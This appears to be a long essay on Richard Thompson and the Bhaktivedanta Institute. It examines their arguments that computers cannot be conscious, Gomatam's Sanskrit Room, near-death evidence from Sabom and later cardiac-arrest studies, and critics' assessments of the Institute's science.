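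Thompson held that the self has its own intelligence, which it uses to read the brain. In Gomatam's theory, the self presumably has real thoughts and feelings too, since matter copies them, but in ordinary life matter does the thinking. This makes capable AI much easier for him to accept, since his theory would lead us to expect programs that prove theorems and refer to themselves as "I". But if matter thinks, feels and wills, the self seems only to watch, rather like the passenger in the chariot that he described in 1990.

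Feeling is the hardest part of Gomatam's theory to make sense of. A plastic apple really has weight, so if matter has feelings in the same way, it really feels and is conscious in the usual sense of the word. Gomatam may be referring only to a feeling's effects, such as making someone pull their hand off a hot stove and avoid it next time. That reading is coherent, but it leaves open whether a machine with all of those effects would also feel pain. We can cut open a plastic apple and find no flesh or seeds, but nobody has a comparable way to check a machine for consciousness.

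### The Sanskrit Room

In 2009 Gomatam proposed the Sanskrit Room as an alternative to Searle's Chinese Room. It rests on a distinction between tokens, which are marks with a shape, and symbols, which are marks with a meaning. A photocopier handles the letters on a page as tokens, while a reader takes them as symbols. Gomatam argues that understanding a language involves both. He says that classical physics can explain how a machine handles tokens, but that within classical physics the meaning of a symbol exists only in somebody's mind.

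Searle would accept most of that. But Gomatam wants a new physics in which meaning is as objective as mass. He would apply the Schrödinger equation, the central equation of quantum mechanics, directly to everyday objects. He would leave out the Born rule, which physicists use to turn the equation's solutions into probabilities for what they will measure. He thinks this could lead to a new theory of computing, in which a machine manipulates meanings as well as shapes.

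Physicists use those probabilities to test quantum mechanics, so without the Born rule, Gomatam needs another way to connect the equation to observations. He has proposed a direction for research rather than a finished theory. Henry Stapp, the physicist who spoke at the Institute's 1990 conference, wrote that the paper "contains the germ of an important idea", a comment that the Institute quotes on its profile page. Stronger praise seems hard to justify. If the idea did work, Gomatam would have shown how to build a machine that handles meaning, though by his own account of matter it still would not be conscious. That is an odd result for an argument modelled on the Chinese Room, which was meant to show that a computer running a program does not understand meaning.

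### What devotees write about AI now

Writers in the wider movement disagree in much the same way. ISKCON Desire Tree's report on a lecture by Svayam Bhagavan Keshava Swami, *BBT Africa Hosts Fascinating Lecture Exploring AI, Humanity, and God*, says that AI "surpasses human intelligence" but has no compassion or love. Folknet's *Can AI Replace Consciousness?*, from the youth programme of ISKCON Bangalore, accepts that machines can think but calls their intelligence borrowed and their awareness simulated.

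Madhudvisa dasa disagrees. In comments below *Are Computer Games Really Conscious?* (2024), an article on a Hare Krishna website, he wrote that using neural networks to imitate intelligence "will fail", because the brain is an input-output device with no intelligence of its own. A reader, Dan Stowe, asked about Alzheimer's disease, which seems to damage intelligence by damaging the brain. Madhudvisa answered that brain damage only garbles the messages going in and out. The *Gita* gives him some support, since it lists intelligence separately from the gross elements that make up brains and chips. But he predicted that neural networks would fail to imitate intelligence, and they have plainly succeeded.

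The article itself tries to prove that minds do something no computer can. It asks for whole numbers that satisfy three equations at once:

6w + 2x² − y³ = 0

5xy − z² + 6 = 0

w² − w + 2x − y + z − 3 = 0

The equations have no solution in whole numbers. The first equation makes y even, and the second then makes z even. In the third, everything before the 3 adds up to an even number, so subtracting 3 leaves an odd number, which can't be zero. A program that tried one set of numbers after another would run forever, while a person sees the answer in a minute. But a programmer can also write a program that checks for odd and even numbers. The article cites the mathematician Yuri Matiyasevich, who proved that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every problem of this kind, but there is no evidence that any human can do that either.

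Chaitanya Charan, an ISKCON author, argues in The Spiritual Scientist's *Can robots be conscious?* that progress in AI supports belief in the soul. He writes that when Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, Kasparov was disgusted and C. J. Tan, who led the IBM team, was delighted, but the computer felt nothing. He reasons that Tan's brain also only processes signals, so Tan's delight must have come from a soul. The essay gives a good reason to distinguish winning at chess from enjoying it. But the argument for a soul also assumes that no kind of signal processing can produce feeling, and Deep Blue's victory is no evidence for that. Charan quotes Searle in support, although Searle thought that brains produce consciousness.

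The Institute's Indian branches have also taken up the subject. In July 2025 the Karnal branch advertised a talk titled "What is Consciousness and why a machine can't have it?" by Jaynarayan T. Tudu of the Indian Institute of Technology in Tirupati (Bhaktivedanta Institute, *Upcoming Online Science & Spirituality Lecture Series*, 2025). The Kolkata branch helped organize a seminar at Gauhati University that October (Bhaktivedanta Institute, *Artificial Intelligence & Consciousness*, 2025), and the Vijayawada branch held one with the same title in December.

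Some devotees use language models. Arya Siddhanta Dasa, in *AI for the Golden Age*, calls AI a tool of the material energy that can help spread Krishna consciousness if people use it in a spirit of devotion. Kāla-Svarūpa Dāsa, in *Vibe Siddhanta and The Dangers of AI*, objects to a plan for Google's Gemini to write most of the new articles in Vanipedia, an online collection of Prabhupada's teachings, with a target of 1,000 in one month. The plan's supporters evidently think a machine does not need a soul to explain Prabhupada's teachings, including those about the soul.

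Swami Sarvapriyananda, a monk from a rival Hindu school, has gone further than any of these authors. He heads the Vedanta Society of New York and teaches Advaita Vedanta, which holds that there is ultimately only one, impersonal consciousness. He told a conference in Delhi that AI can do what the greatest human minds can do, "and better", as IANS reported in *AI could be humanity's 4th great ego shock* (2026). He also said people should treat AI as a person, although he did not think this implied it was conscious.

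### Could a soul enter a machine?

Someone at Radhadesh seems to have asked Thompson this. The question is unclear on the recording, but he replied that "for that to happen", the subtle mind would have to interact somehow with the computer's electronics. He did not rule this out, but went on to discuss how a mind might act on a brain. He mentioned a professor from Shanghai who had found chaotic behaviour in models of glial cells, which surround and support neurons. In a chaotic system a tiny push can grow into a large effect, so a mind might need to push only very slightly.

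Samkhya, an older Hindu school, also classes mind and intelligence as matter. According to Indian Philosophy Blog's *Natural and Artificial Intelligence, and Consciousness, Part II* (2020), a Samkhya philosopher would ask whether people can build a machine to which a consciousness can attach itself through the ego. Gaudiya Vaishnavas would add that the Supersoul decides which body each self receives, so even a suitable machine might have no self.

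If Thompson's suggestion about chaos were right, ordinary computers would make poor bodies. Engineers design digital circuits so that small disturbances do not turn a 0 into a 1, so a subtle mind could hardly affect them. That would be a better reason to distinguish computers from people than the difference in origin he gave in his slideshow. But it would not apply to a machine that used amplified random electrical noise to make decisions, and it would not rule out a self that was merely aware of what a computer was doing. On Gomatam's view, a self needn't do any of the thinking, so a computer with a self and one without could give the same answers.

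## What evidence was offered for a non-material self, and what do critics say?

Thompson admitted that reasoning about computers could not establish that the self is an atma. He also needed evidence that a mind can work apart from a brain, and in the 1988 talk at Radhadesh he looked for it in medicine. He told the audience that his medical cases did not prove his theory, but that they might open "a fruitful line of inquiry".

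### Seizures and brain surgery

Wilder Penfield (1891–1976), a neurosurgeon in Montreal, studied people with epilepsy who carried on with complicated tasks during a seizure, such as walking home through traffic. Thompson described a girl who sometimes had seizures while practising the piano. She kept playing the right notes, but her mother could hear that she was playing without feeling. Penfield suggested that during such seizures the brain runs as an automaton, without the input it usually gets from another source. Thompson took that source to be his non-physical programmer.

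These cases suggest that people can do complicated things with little or no awareness, which fits Thompson's view that behaviour is poor evidence of consciousness. They are weaker evidence for a separate mind. Researchers later scanned patients during similar seizures and found that activity fell in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes that are normally active when people are awake and attentive. We would expect this drop if consciousness depended on those areas.

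Patients usually remember nothing of these attacks, which is hard to reconcile with Thompson's view that the mind has senses and a memory of its own. He could answer that the mind's memories of the attacks never reached the brain. But he thought such memories did reach the brain after the near-death experiences he relied on most, and he didn't explain the difference.

Thompson also cited operations in which surgeons removed one half of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, under local anaesthetic. He said the patient stayed conscious throughout, though afterwards half the body was paralysed and the patient might be unable to speak. This shows that a person can be conscious with only half of the cerebrum, but the patient still has the brainstem, where a much smaller injury can cause a coma.

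Other surgery raises a problem for an indivisible self. Roger Sperry, whom the Institute counts among the speakers at its 1990 conference, won his Nobel Prize for studying patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In his experiments, patients could often recognize an object with one half of the brain while saying, with the half that controlled speech, that they saw nothing. Researchers still disagree about whether such a patient has one stream of consciousness or two. If there are two, it is hard to see how a self without parts could have both.

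Thompson's last case was a Russian soldier who could neither speak nor write after a head wound in the Second World War. Helpers showed him words cut from newspapers until he recognized the one he wanted, and he composed essays about his condition this way. Thompson compared him to someone using a damaged computer. The comparison is reasonable, but so is the ordinary explanation that the bullet destroyed the parts of the brain that produce words and spared those that recognize them. Deciding between the two theories would require a case in which the mind works while the brain does not.

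### Sabom's cardiac patients

Thompson thought the cardiologist Michael Sabom had found such cases. Sabom had read *Life after Life*, Raymond Moody's popular collection of near-death stories, and thought it unscientific, so he began to question his own patients. Sabom (2003) recalls in *The Shadow of Death* that his first study covered 116 people who had come close to death. Of these, 71 remembered something from the time they were unconscious, and 32 said they had seen their own bodies from outside.

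Sabom compared what these 32 people said with their medical records and with standard procedure. Twenty-six gave only general impressions that he could not check. The other six described details, such as where the doctors placed the defibrillator paddles, and he found their accounts surprisingly accurate.

To see whether experienced patients could guess such things, he asked 25 others with similar backgrounds, but no near-death experience, to describe a resuscitation as if watching from the corner of the room. Two described nothing, and 20 of the remaining 23 made major errors. One thought doctors delivered the shock through a needle in the heart.

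Thompson told his audience that "a significant number" of Sabom's patients had given very detailed descriptions and that none had made a serious mistake. There were six such patients. Sabom's comparison with patients who had not reported leaving their bodies was also uneven. He asked those patients for a full description of a resuscitation in general, whereas most of the patients who reported leaving their bodies were too vague to be wrong. The six described their own resuscitations, at which they had been present and may have heard or felt something.

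Sabom replied that nobody in the room was likely to have mentioned many of the visual details aloud. His best example comes from a retired air force pilot, whose interview J. Kenneth Arnette quotes in a favourable review of *Recollections of Death*, Sabom's 1982 book. The pilot said the defibrillator's meter had one fixed needle and one that moved, which was true of models in use in 1973, when his heart stopped. This detail is hard to explain by hearing alone, but he gave the interview five years later and might have seen such a machine at another time. The first thing he remembered was hearing the emergency call over the intercom, so he could evidently hear at the start.

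Even researchers who take survival after death seriously have doubts about this kind of evidence. In *Do Any Near-Death Experiences Provide Evidence for the Survival of Human Personality* (1998), Cook, Greyson and Stevenson call Sabom's comparison a notable attempt to test whether patients really see from outside their bodies, but they judge the evidence for survival from near-death experiences "far from compelling". They point out that some patients may still hear under anaesthetic, that witnesses are often no longer available when someone investigates, and that everyone who reports such an experience was still alive.

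The dispute continued in the *Journal of Near-Death Studies*. In *Does Paranormal Perception Occur in Near-Death Experiences?*, Augustine (2007) reviewed the reports of accurate perception and found the case for anything paranormal inadequate. Greyson (2007) replied in *Comments on "Does Paranormal Perception Occur in Near-Death Experiences?"*. He accused Augustine of relying on speculation from the popular media, but agreed that addressing the issues Augustine raised would improve the research.

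In a 2003 radio interview, *Maya*, Thompson added a case that he considered stronger. Surgeons had cooled a woman's body and drained her blood for a brain operation, and afterwards she described things that happened "during that time period". He didn't name her, but this is evidently Pam Reynolds, whose 1991 operation Sabom investigated. On Sabom's timetable, she saw the bone saw and heard a remark about her small blood vessels at about 8:40 in the morning, but the surgeons did not begin to cool her until 10:50. Her brain therefore still had blood and had not stopped working when she saw and heard these things. Her account is still puzzling, because she was under a general anaesthetic, with her eyes taped shut and small speakers in her ears. She also recalled a tunnel, a light and dead relatives from later on, but nobody could check those memories against events in the operating room.

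### Cardiac arrest since Sabom

Later researchers enrolled patients at the time of their cardiac arrest and interviewed the survivors, instead of seeking out people who already reported near-death experiences. These experiences were less common than in Sabom's first study. In 2001, Pim van Lommel's Dutch team reported them in 62 of 344 patients, and Sam Parnia's British team in 4 of 63. The Dutch patients who had been unconscious longest were no more likely than the others to report one.

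Parnia then tried to test directly whether patients see from above. His team put pictures on high shelves in hospital rooms, where only someone looking down from near the ceiling could see them. In results published in 2014, two of the 140 survivors they interviewed remembered seeing and hearing their resuscitation, but neither had been in a room with a shelf.

BioEdge's *Some patients recall death experiences after heart attacks* (2026) reports that his next study covered 567 patients who received CPR in hospital. Fewer than 10% recovered enough to go home. This time a tablet displayed pictures and headphones played the names of fruit. The team was able to interview 28 survivors, and 11 of them had memories or perceptions that suggested some consciousness. None identified the pictures, but one identified the fruit, which fits the older suspicion that some patients can hear.

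With so few people to interview, these results don't rule out seeing from outside the body, but they don't support it either. The recordings of brain activity weakened Thompson's argument more. Sabom had reasoned that the brain's electrical activity goes flat within about 20 seconds of a cardiac arrest, so the brain could not have produced what patients reported from several minutes later. According to BioEdge, nearly 40% of a subset of Parnia's patients had brain activity that returned to normal or nearly normal, in some cases as late as an hour into CPR. The researchers did not match this activity to particular memories, but it means that a patient's brain may still work after the heart has stopped.

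### How could a mind move a brain?

If a non-physical mind exists, it has to affect the body somehow. In 1988 Thompson suggested that chaos could amplify a very slight influence from the mind. Suppose a disturbance in the brain doubles every hundredth of a second. After forty doublings, which take less than half a second, it is about a trillion times its original size.

Physicists hold that a system's total energy stays the same unless something outside adds or removes some. Critics of interactionism since Leibniz have objected that a mind could not move matter, even slightly, without breaking a law of this kind. A dualist can fairly answer that the law covers only systems that nothing outside acts on, and that a brain with a mind is not such a system. The law alone therefore does not refute Thompson. But if a mind does act on the brain, neurons should sometimes fire without a sufficient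 physical cause, and nobody has shown that they do. A small enough push might escape detection, so the lack of evidence does not rule out the theory, but this also makes the theory hard to test.

Chaos also creates a difficulty, because if any slight disturbance can have large effects, the mind must know exactly which disturbance will raise the arm and which will make the leg kick.

Thompson's later proposal deals with this better. The synopsis of his 2003 book, *MAYA*, describes nature as perhaps "like a computer simulation interfaced with conscious observers". His model was the virtual-reality system that Jaron Lanier developed in the 1980s, in which a person wears a helmet with small screens and a glove that moves a simulated hand. The person's consciousness remains outside the simulation. Thompson compares the self to this user, and matter, including the brain, to the simulated world.

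In the interview about the book, Thompson said that the laws of physics allow many possible futures, so the system computes some in advance and the user acts by picking one. Someone who wants to move a pencil picks a future in which their arm moves it. The mind does not push anything and needn't know which neurons to disturb. Thompson said the world could therefore follow the laws of physics "strictly" while intentions still had effects.

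That claim is wrong if the choice is between quantum outcomes, because quantum physics also fixes how likely each outcome is. An event with a one-in-a-million chance would happen far too often if it happened whenever someone wanted a pencil. The proposal avoids the objection about energy but violates these probabilities. If the user always kept to the correct frequencies, people could not reliably pick up pencils.

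Thompson welcomed such deviations as evidence. He cited experiments at Princeton in which people tried to will a random generator to produce more ones or more zeros, and the results seemed to shift slightly. He called this a "leakage" of the mind's control beyond the body. But in 2000 the Princeton group and two German laboratories reported that they had tried to repeat the main result and failed.

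Thompson used the same model to explain near-death experiences. He proposed that the interface between self and brain has its own ways of processing information, so it can continue to see when the brain shuts down. But someone who loses the visual cortex in an accident goes blind, and Thompson needed to explain why the interface doesn't take over if it can see without any brain.

In the interview, Thompson introduced maya simply as an idea from "Eastern philosophy", but his version is Vaishnava. Shankara, the most influential teacher of Advaita Vedanta, also called the world maya, although he held that separate selves are ultimately part of the illusion. The idea of a simulation with many real users fits Thompson's school much better, and it also leaves open whether the system could connect a user to a computer.

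### Is the soul an "intelligent designer"?

In *Vedic Creationism in America*, Meera Nanda, a philosopher of science who trained as a microbiologist, compares the Institute's reasoning with intelligent design, the theory that living things are too complex to have arisen without a designer. She argues that intelligent design proponents insert God to explain complex organs, while the Institute inserts the atma to explain consciousness. She says both groups ignore research that offers natural explanations.

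The first part of her criticism is largely right, since Thompson did fill a gap in science with a being that has its own mind. But her comparison treats the two gaps as alike. Biologists can describe how an eye evolves from a patch of light-sensitive cells, through stages still found in living animals, whereas nobody has a comparable account of why brain activity feels like anything.

Later research has made that plainer. In 2025 *Nature* published a test of two leading theories of consciousness, which supporters of both had helped to design. The global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, with an important role for the front of the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another as a whole, and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain. The researchers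 recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, which the researchers did not find. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front when a picture disappeared, but the researchers found little sign of it. The same year, a large group of researchers argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that integrated information theory is not scientific.

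These theories also disagree about AI. According to workspace theory, a computer could be conscious if it broadcast information in the right way. According to integrated information theory, a conventional computer is not conscious, whatever program it runs, because consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects in its circuits. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues listed features that several theories associate with consciousness, so that researchers can look for them in AI systems. In 2023 they concluded that no system then available was a strong candidate, but that engineers faced no obvious technical barrier to building one. They assumed for this purpose that the right computations are enough for consciousness, which Thompson denied.

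The neuroscientist Anil Seth also doubts that assumption. In a 2025 paper he argued that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and therefore on processes such as metabolism that a digital computer lacks. Seth shares Thompson's doubts about conscious computers without believing in a soul. Nanda overstated what science had explained, but the open question she passed over is no more evidence for the atma than for a theory like Seth's.

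### The Institute's science and Thompson's reputation

Scholars of religion have mostly asked why a devotional movement wanted a science institute. In his book *Prophets and Protons*, Benjamin Zeller studied ISKCON and two other new religions and found that science had become so dominant that all three felt they had to appeal to it for legitimacy (summarized in Rowland 2013, *Prophets and Protons*). Zeller also traced changes in Prabhupada's approach to science (outlined in Broo 2022, *ISKCON and intelligent design*). Prabhupada first treated the discovery of antimatter as evidence for a spiritual world, then presented his teaching as a science in its own right, and finally denounced empirical science.

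Broo also cites Oliver Zambon and Thomas Aechtner, who found that Prabhupada's statements about evolution varied more than his reputation suggests. He often ridiculed Darwin, but in a 1972 conversation he accepted natural selection as a law that Krishna had made. Singh, the Institute's first director, later wrote that Vedanta might be able to absorb Darwin's theory if biologists allowed for the soul. Both men objected mainly to leaving God and the self out of the explanation, and Thompson makes the same complaint about theories of consciousness.

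C. Mackenzie Brown, a professor of religion in Texas, gives the fullest account of Thompson in *Hindu and Christian Creationism* (2002). He calls Thompson's academic credentials solid and says he had a sophistication that Prabhupada's remarks on science lacked. Thompson did not insult scientists or constantly appeal to scripture. But Brown shows that the chapter on evolution in *Mechanistic and Nonmechanistic Science* makes much the same case as Christian creationists do, including the charge that biologists ignore fossils that do not fit their theory.

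Thompson and Cremo expanded that charge to more than 900 pages in *Forbidden Archeology*. They collected reports, many from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, of human bones, tools and footprints in very old rock, and argued that scientists had filtered them out. Brown discusses one case, a supposed shoe print in Utah shale more than 500 million years old. Thompson inspected it and saw "no obvious reason" why it could not be genuine. Brown remarks that nobody mentions what qualified Thompson, a mathematician, to judge. The accepted evidence dates the first members of our species to about 300,000 years ago.

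*Forbidden Archeology* made Thompson widely known as a creationist, and Nanda puts the word "scientists" in quotation marks when she applies it to him and Cremo. The book doesn't refute his argument about computers, because anyone can examine the square-root program and decide whether its higher levels are real without trusting him. But his audience had to rely on him to choose the medical cases and report them fairly. The book is a good reason to check those reports, and his accounts of Sabom's patients and of Pam Reynolds both made the evidence sound stronger than it was.

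Other devotees have continued to use this evidence. The Danish writer Leif Jensen argues in *Rethinking Darwin* (2010) that near-death experiences and memories of past lives show that consciousness is not material. Broo notes that the material was familiar from the Institute's publications, that Jensen had updated it only a little, and that scientists do not seem to have responded to the book.

Philosophers of mind have paid just as little attention to Thompson. None seems to have published a detailed reply to his argument about computers, even though the Institute invited several to its conferences. *Mechanistic and Non-Mechanistic Science by Richard L. Thompson* (Tepi, 2004) is an enthusiastic review of the 1981 book on a devotee's website. Tepi could not find "any weakness in his argument", but wrote that it would take someone far more knowledgeable to do the book justice. The most useful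 criticism comes from philosophers who were answering someone else, such as Chalmers in his reply to Searle.
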